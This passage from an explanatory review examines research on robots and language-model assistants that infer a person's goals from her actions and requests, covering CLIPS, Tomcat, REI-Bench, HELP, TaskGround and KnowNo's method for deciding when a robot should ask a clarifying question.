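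Several commands may fit the same words, so CLIPS adds up the possibilities. If u is her request and c is a command, then

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

where the sum runs over all the commands the plan could produce.

### Combining her words with her actions

Bayes' rule then combines both kinds of evidence. Without the factors that are the same for every goal, the posterior is

P(g, π | her actions and words) ∝ P(g, π) × ∏ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜʰ | sₜ, π)

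The product runs over the time steps t, and the factor for words applies only when she speaks.

The formula leaves out the robot's own actions, even though the joint plan covers them. To see why, suppose the robot has stood still for three turns. If she wanted only plates on the table, the robot would stay idle under the joint plan with probability, say, 0.9 on each turn. If she wanted cutlery too, it would be expected to fetch forks, so that probability would drop to 0.3. If the robot counted its own idleness as evidence, it would favour "only plates" by 0.9³ to 0.3³, or 27 to 1, and conclude that she doesn't need help just because it hasn't been helping.

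The mistake is treating the robot's behaviour as a product of her plan. The robot stood still because it hadn't yet inferred her goal, so its stillness is not evidence of what that goal is. The same mistake could also make errors reinforce themselves, since a robot that wrongly fetched a bowl would count that as evidence that she wanted bowls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier work on cooperation allowed this kind of reasoning. They prevent it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation, which marks an action as an intervention from outside the model.

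The robot can still learn from her reaction to what it does. If it brings forks and she starts laying them out, that counts as evidence in the usual way.

### Acting before the goal is certain

Each hypothesis i, a goal with its plan, now has a probability wᵢ. The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

aʳ* = argmin Σ wᵢ × Qᵢ(s, aʰ, aʳ)

Qᵢ is the estimated cost of reaching goal i if the robot takes action aʳ now. The robot repeats the calculation after each action.

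In one of the household problems, the person puts three plates on the dinner table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many. CLIPS has a list of 12 possible goals for this scene: setting the table for one to four people, with plates alone, plates and cutlery, or plates, cutlery and bowls. The example below uses four of these goals and invented probabilities.

| Goal | Probability of her actions | Probability of her words | Product | Posterior |
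|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three places, plates only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three places with cutlery | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Three places with cutlery and bowls | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Four places with cutlery | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Her actions alone favour "plates only", because someone who also wanted cutlery could have started with the forks. Her request for forks rules that goal out, since a plan for plates alone includes no forks. It also makes goals with bowls or a fourth place setting somewhat less likely, because she could have asked for a bowl or the missing plate instead.

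The robot can start work without choosing between the three remaining goals, because all of them need at least three forks and three knives. It has a decision to make only after it has brought three sets. Suppose an unwanted fourth set costs 4 steps to fetch and put back, and a missing set costs 6 steps to get later:

| | Three places (0.8) | Four places (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at three sets | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
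| Bring a fourth set | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

The robot should stop at three sets, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also conclude for this scene. But if the cutlery were in another room and a second trip took 20 steps, stopping at three would add 0.2 × 20 = 4 steps on average. In that case the robot should bring a fourth set, even though it estimates an 80 per cent chance that she needs only three. A robot that acted only on the most likely goal would stop at three in both cases.

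A problem from the key game has the same structure. The player asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS estimates that she is more likely to want the blue gem than the green one, and the quickest way to the blue gem is through Door 2. But using up the key there would put the green gem out of reach, while Door 3 leads to both. CLIPS unlocks Door 3 because the route to the blue gem is only slightly slower, and she can still reach the green gem if she wants that one.

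### The literal assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with assistants that follow the words of a request without considering the person's earlier actions or her goal. Each of these assistants lists every command the robot could carry out in the current scene, with up to three key actions in the game or four in the home. All commands start out equally likely, and a language model rates how well the request fits each one. The assistant draws ten commands from the resulting probabilities, and its score is the average over the ten.

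A command such as "pick up a red key" may fit several keys. The "naive" literal assistant picks a matching key at random, while the "efficient" one picks whichever satisfies the command with the least effort. The household problems have only one literal assistant because this distinction made no difference there.

The literal assistant stops helping once it has carried out the command, so the person makes all the remaining moves in the game and picks up all the remaining items in the home. This makes its plans longer even when it understood the request. The limit of four actions may also matter. If each action picks up one item, the literal assistant could never bring three forks and three knives in response to a single request. CLIPS has the same limit on commands, but it treats a command as only a clue to a longer plan.

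Two other assistants used the CLIPS calculation with part of the evidence missing. One ignored her words, and the other ignored her actions.

### Results at home and in the key game

The 25 household problems took place in VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic tasks, and covered salads and stews, table setting, and drinks with or without food. In ten of them, the person made more than one request. The key game, Doors, Keys & Gems, had 30 problems, each with four possible gems and a single instruction from the person.

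In the table, precision is the share of the help the assistant chose, such as keys or items, that was correct. Recall is the share of the correct help that it chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| | Probability given to true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VirtualHome** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
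| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |
| **Doors, Keys & Gems** | | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

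In VirtualHome, the literal assistant's plans were 1.48 times as long as those of CLIPS (standard error 0.08), and the person had to do 1.54 times as much work.

The plan lengths probably overstate the harm from misreading requests, because the literal assistant stopped early. Precision and recall are more informative, especially for comparing the literal assistant with the one that used words only. Both saw the same request and current scene, but only the words-only assistant considered what the person might be planning. In the key game, this raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90 and recall from 0.54 to 0.83. So considering the person's goal helped even without a record of her actions, although her position on the grid may have provided some of the same information.

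In VirtualHome, considering her goal raised recall from 0.70 to 0.96 but did not improve precision. The words-only assistant brought most of what she needed, but also many items she didn't. Also considering her actions raised precision from 0.59 to 0.87. This fits the dinner-table example, where the request names the kind of item and the plates show how many are needed.

Human raters took part only in the key game, so there is no comparison between CLIPS and people on the household problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people online and showed each of them 15 problems, which gave 50 answers per problem. The raters ticked every gem they thought was a likely goal and every key or door they thought the robot should deal with. CLIPS gave the true goal a slightly higher probability than the raters did and chose the right help more often. Its judgements correlated closely with theirs,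 at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the robot's actions.

### Averaging over goals compared with picking one

Better inference explains only part of these results. To test the action rule separately, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues kept the CLIPS posterior but had the robot draw one goal from it at random and follow the plan for that goal. In VirtualHome, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.59, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and plans became 22 per cent longer. In the key game, precision and recall both fell from 0.97 to 0.91. In the problem with two red doors, this robot unlocked the riskier one 66 per cent of the time.

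The test exaggerates the disadvantage of settling on one goal. A robot that must choose one goal would normally take the most probable, as FISER does, and would be right more often than one that draws at random. At the dinner table, it would act on "three places with cutlery" every time instead of 60 per cent of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not report results for a robot that always takes the most probable goal.

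Averaging can also do worse than drawing a goal at random. In one key-game problem, the person took an inefficient route and CLIPS inferred the wrong goal. The averaging robot confidently did the wrong thing, while the robot that drew goals at random sometimes helped by luck.

In all these tests, the robot stopped updating its beliefs once the person had made her request. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep learning from what she did next, CLIPS improved a little in the key game, reaching a precision and recall of 1.00. The actions-only assistant improved far more. In VirtualHome, its plans had been 30 per cent longer than those of the original CLIPS, and this fell to 3 per cent. A robot that can keep watching therefore has less need to interpret the request correctly at the start, as long as its early mistakes are easy to undo.

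### Short lists and a cooperative partner

CLIPS chose among 4 gems in the game and among 6 to 12 goals in the home. It considers every goal and, for each one, the commands the person might have had in mind. That is feasible for 12 goals but not for the more than 300,000 in HandMeThat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest concentrating on a changing sample of likely goals, but they did not need to here. They also decided by hand which actions were worth mentioning, and for VirtualHome they wrote their own formula for estimating how much effort remained to reach a goal.

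The simulated person suits the method well because, after her request, she follows a joint plan towards her true goal. She stops counting on the robot only when its actions look ten times more likely to be random than helpful. Real people may forget that the robot is there, change their minds or do things in an odd order. The inefficient route that misled CLIPS in the key game was a mild example of such behaviour.

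CLIPS can't ask questions. Its action rule also assigns no value to gathering information, because it evaluates each action as if the robot will know the true goal right afterward, whether or not it tries to find out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose having the robot plan ahead over what it might learn, and eventually letting it speak.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the fixed list and the lack of questions with BALI, a method for a robot that helps someone cook. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and revises the list as she continues. The robot scores how useful each possible action would be for every plausible dish and for her stated preferences, then adds up each action's scores. It asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the penalty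 for interrupting her, which is high just after a question and falls with time.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the robot had no list of dishes. Without asking questions, BALI named the right dish at 57.5 per cent of time steps, hardly better than the 56.4 per cent of a small language model prompted mainly with the person's preferences. Yet BALI made 4.9 mistakes per session, while the small model made 13.1. This is probably because the right dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, so actions that suited several dishes were usually useful. But BALI also planned ahead, so averaging over dishes may not explain the whole difference. When BALI asked about two questions per session, its mistakes fell to 4.1 using a small model and 3.1 using a larger one.

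BALI is slow, taking 12 to 14 seconds per step on a powerful graphics card. Ghose and colleagues tested it with only three real people, all from their research group. Its scores are a language model's ratings of relevance, which lack the clear meaning of the costs in CLIPS.

Language models can also replace the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with what the person did. This follows the logic of inverse planning without needing a hand-built model of the task, but the accuracy of the likelihoods depends on the language model's predictions.

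CLIPS receives the person's words as error-free text, but a real robot has to recognise speech in a noisy kitchen. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the inferred goal and joint plan to work out what the person said. In simulated homes, it followed noisy spoken instructions better than leading speech and language models and came close to human accuracy.

### How dated is the GPT-4V comparison?

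GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, did worst in the key game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave a November 2023 preview of the model the rules, the instruction and one still picture, the last frame of the animation that the human raters saw. It often misread the picture, placing gems behind the wrong doors or referring to labels that weren't there. Its reasoning about keys and doors was more coherent, so the researchers suspected that a written description of the grid would help.

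Later models did much better even from pictures. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used an expanded version of the same two-player game to test LIRAS, in which a language model writes a description of the game and an inverse planner does the inference. They measured how closely each system's judgements matched those of human raters:

| | Correlation with human judgements |
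|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.81 |
| LIRAS | 0.78 |
| LIRAS without the inverse planner | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.11 |

By mid-2025, a general reasoning model could match an inverse planner in this game. The planner seemed more reliable when the rules were unusual. In a single-player version where one key opened every door of its colour, o3's correlation fell to 0.52, while LIRAS's was 0.75. The confidence intervals overlap, though, because there were only 16 puzzles.

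LIRAS without the planner is the most useful comparison for judging explicit inference. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the same formal description of the game in both versions, but without the planner it also answered the questions itself. The drop from 0.78 to 0.53 suggests that a weak model benefits when a separate program calculates the probabilities, even when the model already has a clear description of the scene. The same test with o3 would show whether strong models benefit too.

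Language models have also become better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-5 solved 205 standard planning problems, about as many as the established planning program LAMA, while GPT-4.1 solved 20. However, the goal was given in each of those problems. GPT-5.4 made errors when it had to recognise goals from partial plans, which shows that planning well isn't enough to infer what someone wants.

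### Tomcat: inferring intent by prompting

Saad and colleagues gave language models a text version of the key game. Their agent, Tomcat, receives the grid, the coordinates of every object, a description of the person's movements, and her instruction. It explains which gem she seems to want, describes how to help, and lists the actions for the robot and the person. Tomcat infers intent before acting, but unlike CLIPS it names one goal and gives no probabilities.

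The test had 20 scenarios on 16 grids adapted from the CLIPS problems. Eight instructions were clear, six incomplete and six ambiguous. Saad and colleagues ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with two prompts. One prompt had two solved examples with full grids, and the other had seven without grids, plus extra rules such as checking the answer against the current grid.

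They also recruited 52 students, who each worked through ten scenarios with the same information as the two-example prompt, except that they saw animations.

| | Examples | Right gem | Optimal actions | Correct full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Two | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| | Seven | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| | Seven | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Two | 5% | 30% | 5% |
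| | Seven | 30% | 51% | 30% |
| Students | Two | 80% | 86% | 71% |

With seven examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students, who had only two. But GPT-4o got 17 of 20 gems right, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 64 to 95 per cent, so the test is too small to show that it matches the students. When the models also had only two examples, the students beat GPT-4o by 30 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 20, although the difference for DeepSeek-R1 just misses statistical significance.

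In the hardest scenario for the students, a person asks, "Can you go get the red key?" while walking towards a blue key. One red key is easy to reach, and another is behind a blue door. Her movement shows that she plans to fetch the blue key herself, so the robot should bring the accessible red one. Only 56 per cent of the students identified her goal, and some tried to get the key behind the door. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both got it right with seven examples.

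### What Tomcat can show about explicit inference

Tomcat's results don't show whether inferring the person's goal first works better than choosing actions directly, because both prompts tell the model to work out which gem she wants and to give that reasoning before the actions. The prompts differ in the number and form of their examples and in the extra rules.

The longer prompt did help. Saad and colleagues' significance tests imply that GPT-4o found the right gem in eight scenarios with seven examples but not with two, and in one scenario with two but not with seven. The counts were four and zero for DeepSeek-R1, and five and zero for Gemma. But Saad and colleagues chose seven examples through repeated trials and don't mention using separate scenarios for those trials, so the higher scores may be somewhat inflated.

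The results also show that telling a model to infer intent is not enough by itself. Gemma was given that instruction and two examples, but it found the right gem in one scenario out of 20. A better guess about the goal also doesn't always lead to better help. With the longer prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on gems rose by 20 points, but its score for optimal actions stayed at 73.5 per cent. In one scenario that required two red keys, it fetched the nearer key and wrongly decided that walls blocked the way to the other.

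A direct test would add a prompt with the same seven situations and correct actions but no statement of the person's goal. Another version could tell the model which gem she wants, as in HandMeThat's oracle test, to show how many errors remain when the model doesn't have to infer it. Running CLIPS on the same 20 scenarios would show whether considering several possible goals helps where a single guess fails.

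Tomcat also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. With seven examples, GPT-4o correctly labelled all 12 unclear instructions but mislabelled five of the eight clear ones. With two examples, it labelled all 20 instructions unclear, so a robot that used these labels to decide when to ask a question would have asked every time.

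## REI-Bench: rewriting a vague instruction before planning

In HandMeThat and the key game, the best evidence of what a person wants is often what she has just done. In other cases, it can be what she has just said. For example, someone who has been talking about warming up a potato may later ask a robot to put "the heated one" on the table. The request doesn't name the potato, but anyone who followed the conversation knows what she means.

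In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) built a benchmark from requests of this kind. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The benchmark focuses on referring expressions, the phrases people use to pick things out, such as "the potato" and "the heated one". Jiang and colleagues note that vague expressions are especially common in the speech of children and elderly people, whom they think robots should serve more.

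REI-Bench calls these requests vague, but many would count as ambiguous by Sun and colleagues' definition, because the phrase could refer to a few distinct things and the dialogue shows which one is right.

### Nine versions of a household task

In each episode, the robot receives a conversation and then a request worded at one of three levels of clarity. The clear level names the objects, the vaguest replaces the names with expressions like "the heated one", and the middle level mixes the two. Each level is combined with a standard dialogue, one with added noise and a short one, which makes nine conditions with the same underlying tasks.

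Jiang and colleagues tested several planners running on small language models, including the 2022 system SayCan. A planner is a program that turns an instruction into a list of robot actions. Vague wording severely lowered success, and most failures came from plans that left out an object the task needed.

Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that LLaMA3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, could already do with SayCan. Yet the model's overall error rate was 53.1 per cent even when the request named everything.

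That selection complicates the results. A planner that succeeds partly by luck will do worse on a second attempt at the tasks it passed, even if the tasks stay the same. The selection also favours LLaMA3.1-8B over the other models, which may fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to wording. Comparing different treatments of the same model avoids most of this problem.

*RoboIRGBench* (2026) has since applied the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and words directly into robot movements. A person says the red cubes are her favourite, perhaps talks about something else for a while, and then asks the robot to "put one of them into the bin".

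### Restating the task first

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy called Task-Oriented Context Cognition (TOCC). The language model first reads the dialogue and the request and restates the task clearly, then plans from that restatement. In the potato example, the first step should produce something like "Put the potato on the table", so the planner doesn't have to work out what "the heated one" means.

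TOCC is therefore a limited intent-first method. It states the requested task and fills in the referent, but it doesn't infer the person's overall goal or why she wants a potato on the table. It needs no training, unlike FISER, which uses separately trained networks to recognise the task and plan.

Jiang and colleagues compared it with three other ways of prompting the same models:

| Method | What the model does |
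|---|---|
| Warning prompt | Plans as usual, after a warning that the instruction may be vague |
| Chain of thought | Reasons step by step on the way to a plan |
| Worked examples | Plans after seeing solved cases |
| TOCC | Restates the task, then plans in a separate step |

TOCC did best overall. The most useful of the three comparisons is with chain of thought, which also lets the model work out the referent. TOCC adds a definite answer before planning begins. A model that reasons and plans in a single step can mention the potato in its reasoning and still leave it out of the plan.

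### Resolving the reference or removing a distraction

Restating the instruction helped LLaMA3.1-8B most when the wording was clear. It cut the overall error rate by 12.1 points on clear wording, from 53.1 to 41.0 per cent, but by only 3.5 and 7.2 points on the two vague levels. If restating works by resolving vague references, it should have helped more on the vague levels.

When the wording is clear, there is no reference to resolve, because the request already says "the potato". Jiang and colleagues also tried deleting the dialogue, which did almost as well here as restating the request. Most of the 12.1 points therefore seem to come from removing unnecessary dialogue from the planner's input.

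Restating requests with TOCC helped clear requests more than vague ones, so it widened the gap in error rates between them, by 8.6 points for one vague level and 4.9 for the other. A method that mainly recovered missing referents would narrow that gap, as giving the network the person's overall goal generally did in HandMeThat's oracle test.

Restating the instruction may still resolve some references. When the wording is vague, the dialogue can't simply be deleted, because that would remove the mention of the potato. The model has to find the relevant remark and discard the rest, so any gain on vague instructions could come from both shortening the input and identifying the right object. But the model can also pick the wrong remark. If it restates the instruction as "Put the soup on the table", the planner will produce a competent plan for the wrong object.

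A little arithmetic shows how much such mistakes could matter. Let d be the planner's success rate on the original dialogue and request, s its success rate when it receives a correct restatement, and r the share of restatements that are correct. If a wrong restatement always leads to failure, restating helps when

r × s > d

For clear wording, d is 0.469. If LLaMA3.1-8B restated every clear request correctly, s is 0.59, and restating would stop helping once more than about a fifth of the restatements were wrong. Now suppose d is 0.35 on vague wording, a figure invented for illustration. A gain of 3.5 points raises success to 0.385, and if s is still 0.59, r would be about 0.65. About a third of the restatements would then be wrong, but the method would still help slightly because planning from a short, clear sentence is so much easier.

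The dialogue can't be the only reason LLaMA3.1-8B struggles, either. The tasks were chosen because the model could do them, yet it still got 41 per cent of clear requests wrong after restating them, and slightly more when the dialogue was deleted. Luck in the original selection and changes in how the requests were phrased may each explain some of these errors.

A better test would keep the vague request but add the true referent, with and without the rest of the dialogue. Adding the referent would show how much the vagueness lowers performance, and then removing the dialogue would show how much distraction lowers it. A person could also mark each restatement as right or wrong, which would measure r directly.

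### When a warning does harm

Warning a planner that instructions may be vague lowered its success on clear instructions in some cases. The size of the effect for LLaMA3.1-8B is uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues give two error rates for the warning prompt on clear instructions, 53.2 per cent and 60.0 per cent. The error rate without a warning was 53.1 per cent, so the first figure shows practically no change, while the second would be an increase of almost 7 points. The two figures may refer to different versions of the prompt.

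The higher figure is plausible because a model warned about vagueness may look for a second meaning in "the potato" when there isn't one. Similarly, in the Tomcat study, GPT-4o labelled every clear instruction unclear when given two examples. The warning also raises a problem without telling the model how to handle it, whereas TOCC gives it a specific sentence to write.

Whether a warning in the prompt helps a household would depend on how often people are vague. Suppose the warning lowers success by 7 points on clear requests and raises it by 7 on vague ones. In a home where four requests in five are clear, it would lower success by 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 7 = 4.2 points overall. Jiang and colleagues' nine conditions don't reflect how often people use each kind of wording, so an average over them can't show whether such a prompt is worth using.

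### What a separate step can and cannot add

Since TOCC restates the request using only the dialogue and the request, it can't know more about the person than the planner could. Any benefit has to come from using the same information better. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, set out the division of labour in a formula. If C is the conversation, I a possible intention and R the model's response, then

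P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over the possible intentions. The second factor is how well the model infers what the person wants, and the first is how it responds once that is settled. The formula assumes that the conversation has nothing more to contribute after the intention is known.

A restatement replaces this sum with one guess, so it gives up the advantage that CLIPS gets from preparing for several goals, but it makes each step simpler. This can be worthwhile for a model with 8 billion parameters that already loses track of a clear request in a long conversation.

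Liu and colleagues use a similar arrangement for general chat assistants. A "Mediator" rewrites the user's messages as a complete instruction, and a separate assistant carries it out. They report that this recovers much of the performance models lose when users reveal a task bit by bit.

The Mediator does have extra information, because another model writes general guidelines for it after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. One guideline is to treat a user who hasn't approved the last answer as dissatisfied. The gain therefore shows that rewriting helps when it draws on past experience, but is weaker evidence that rewriting alone helps.

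They also argue that bigger models can't close the gap. When a user leaves out something essential, even a bigger model can't recover it from the conversation, so it assumes what an average user would want. This argument is convincing for requests that depend on a person's habits or private preferences, but it doesn't apply to "the heated one", because the earlier dialogue supplies the answer. A stronger model might well resolve that reference without a separate step, and REI-Bench's results for small models can't rule this out.

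Training is another way to improve small models. *FAST-PLAN*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts with exact household tasks in a simulator and uses a language model to make the instructions vague. A planner tries to follow the vague instructions, a second model classifies its failures and writes corrections, and the planner is trained on the results. Qwen and Llama models trained this way succeeded 50 per cent more often than the baselines on REI-Bench. On CLARA, another test of ambiguous commands, their score rose by up to 6 per cent. The smaller gain on CLARA suggests that some of what the models learned was specific to the kind of vagueness in their training, although the benchmarks measure different things.

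### HELP: turning "the clothes" into a list

*REI-Bench* mostly concerns phrases that refer to one object, but a household request can also name a group. Given "Pick up the clothes from the floor and place them in the drawer", the robot must find out that the clothes are a shirt and a pair of jeans.

*HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko et al., 2025) handles this with several language-model components. The first extracts what to look up from the request, here "clothes", and the robot's map or camera system returns the matching objects. A high-level planner then writes one plain instruction for each object, such as "Pick up the shirt", and a low-level planner turns each instruction into commands for moving, picking up and putting down.

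HELP infers the subtasks from the request and a list of objects. It doesn't consider the person's earlier actions or why she wants the clothes put away. If the camera misses a sock, the high-level planner has no information about it.

The tests measure performance on long instructions more than on unclear ones. Korchemnyi and colleagues used templates for picking up and moving objects to generate 200 tasks at each plan length from 2 to 16 actions. The most direct baseline was HELP's own low-level planner, which received the whole instruction at once. Like the other baselines on small models, it was reliable only up to about four actions. HELP's accuracy fell only slightly as plans grew longer. Even GPT-4.1, when prompted directly, matched the reference plan in only 39 per cent of 16-action tasks, partly because it made up object names.

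A long request such as "put the apple on the table, then put the sock in the drawer" needs no inference about what the person means. HELP splits it into two short requests, each simple enough for a small model to manage. Separating interpretation from planning helps here even though there is little to interpret.

Korchemnyi and colleagues also used 812 tasks from ALFRED, a standard collection of household instructions that they chose because its wording is unambiguous. Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, ran every method. The score is the share of plans that matched the reference exactly:

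| Method | Exact match | Information about available objects |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | 64% | Matches object names to those in the home |
| HELP | 35% | None |
| InnerMonologue | 15% | Descriptions of the scene |
| ProgPrompt | 12% | None |

InnerMonologue feeds reports from the scene back to the model as it plans, and ProgPrompt has the model write its plan as program code. HELP has a matching step that replaces an object name in the plan with the most similar name in the home, which helps when the plan refers to the right object by the wrong name. Without this step, HELP led ProgPrompt by 23 points, which is the fairest measure here of what HELP's structure adds. Matching names added another 29 points.

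Exact matching is stricter than the success rate because a different plan could also work, and it doesn't measure whether the robot drops anything. On a real robot in a mock two-room flat, HELP completed 12 of 15 tasks (80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 93 per cent). No other method was tested on the same tasks. The failures included dropped objects and failed grasps, which rewriting the request would not prevent.

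### Clear instructions can still fail

The ALFRED and long-plan results raise a general problem for this kind of research. A robot may do better with rewritten instructions because the new wording is clearer, or because its form is one the robot handles well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, tested these explanations separately with vision-language-action models.

Xu and Wu first had people watch demonstrations of tasks and write the instructions they would give another person. As the tasks grew, people said less about each object and relied more on what the listener could see. Xu and Wu then described each manipulation by its action, object and destination, and recorded how much of this an instruction supplies. "Put the heated one on the table" covers all three parts but directly states only the action and destination, so the listener has to work out the object from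 context. "Put the mug away" omits the destination.

The models were fairly good at finding an object in the scene from its description. They did much worse when the instruction left out part of the task or compressed several manipulations into one phrase, such as a request to sort the objects by colour.

Xu and Wu next spelled out every action, object and destination, so the models had nothing to infer. The models were still more reliable when they received these commands one at a time than all together. Starting each command from a familiar arm position also mattered. A method like HELP would therefore probably improve such a robot's performance even on clear requests, just by issuing short commands in sequence.

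### TaskGround: writing down the result before the actions

TaskGround, the system that Li and colleagues tested on the example of the grandmother expecting a call, infers more than TOCC or HELP. The model uses the request and a description of the whole home to work out the conditions the person wants. Fixed rules and a planning program then turn those conditions into actions. In the baseline, the same model writes the actions directly.

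Li and colleagues used 400 tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. TaskGround raised the success rate for all eight models on all four groups of tasks, by 12 to 48 points. On VirtualHome tasks that depend only on the final state of the home, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 0 to 47.5 per cent and GPT-5's rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent.

The benefit extends to larger models. Averaged over the four groups, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B each gained about 33 points, while GPT-5, using medium reasoning effort, still gained about 22. A model that can already do more of the work in one step has less to gain from dividing it.

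As with REI-Bench, the obvious suspicion is that most of this comes from a shorter input. A direct prompt for the VirtualHome home runs to about 84,300 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and TaskGround's two prompts together come to about 4,700. Li and colleagues tested this by giving models the trimmed description and having them write actions directly. The table gives the share of the intended conditions that each method achieved in VirtualHome:

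| | Full description, direct actions | Trimmed description, direct actions | TaskGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, final state only | 77.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5, order also matters | 49.8% | 49.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, final state only | 18.0% | 43.8% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, order also matters | 21.3% | 15.8% | 52.5% |

Removing clutter helped Qwen3.5-9B a lot on the simpler tasks but lowered its score when the order mattered, because it wrote longer plans with more mistakes. In all four rows, the rest of TaskGround helped more than removing clutter did. In REI-Bench, by contrast, deleting the dialogue gave nearly the whole benefit when the wording was clear. The results probably differ because the grandmother's request is still difficult even in an uncluttered room.

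Some of that remaining work isn't inference, though. In one task, a person on the office sofa asks for the bread, which is in the freezer. Prompted directly, GPT-4.1 sets out to fetch it but tries to grab it without opening the freezer. TaskGround's program opens the door automatically, so it fixes a plan that was based on a correct reading of the request.

In another failure, the plan leaves out something the person wants. Someone with a few minutes for lunch says she will have a sandwich at the counter and sip some water at the table, and asks the robot to get the area ready. She will need a clean cup, but GPT-4o, prompted directly, wipes the surfaces and leaves the cup dirty.

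TaskGround gets the cup washed, but Li and colleagues credit its fixed household rules as well as the model's inference. One rule is, in effect, that serving water requires a clean cup. Li and colleagues wrote the rules before the evaluation and without using the hidden answers, but they still supplied some of the understanding themselves, and a home with different customs would need different rules. When they removed the rules, success fell, although the inference step still produced large gains for several models, including Qwen3.5-9B.

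The tasks also favour a method that commits to one interpretation of a request. Li and colleagues wrote 840 candidate tasks and kept fewer than half, discarding those that failed in the simulator or had an ambiguous intent, among others. The robot can infer the intended meaning of every remaining request from the home, so the benchmark never requires it to ask, for example, which cup the user wants.

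## AmbiK and KnowNo: when the robot should ask

Unlike TaskGround's tasks, many requests can't be resolved just by checking the home. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot can use general knowledge to choose the plastic one, but with two plastic bowls it may have to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for telling these cases apart. Much of the later work on clarifying questions builds on KnowNo or uses it as a baseline.

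### How KnowNo decides

A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo takes the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. Using single letters avoids comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

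When each action matches a different reading of the request, KnowNo's five probabilities amount to a distribution over what the person is asking for, even though KnowNo never outputs her overall goal.

A model can be 90 per cent confident and right much less often than that, so KnowNo doesn't take the confidences at face value. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from examples with known answers. For each of N calibration examples, someone records the right action, and KnowNo calculates a score from the model's confidence f in that action:

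κ = 1 − f(right action)

A high score means that the model gave the right action little chance. KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score q̂. In a new scene, KnowNo keeps every action for which

f(action) ≥ 1 − q̂

If exactly one action survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it asks the person to choose between them.

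In an invented example with nine calibration scenes, the model's confidence in the right action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. For a target of 80 per cent success, ε is 0.2 and KnowNo takes the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, counting from the lowest. That score is 0.70, so KnowNo keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.30. For a target of 90 per cent, it takes the ninth score, 0.90, and the minimum confidence drops to 0.10.

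| Confidence in "plastic bowl" | Confidence in "metal bowl" | Target 80% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Use the plastic bowl | Ask |
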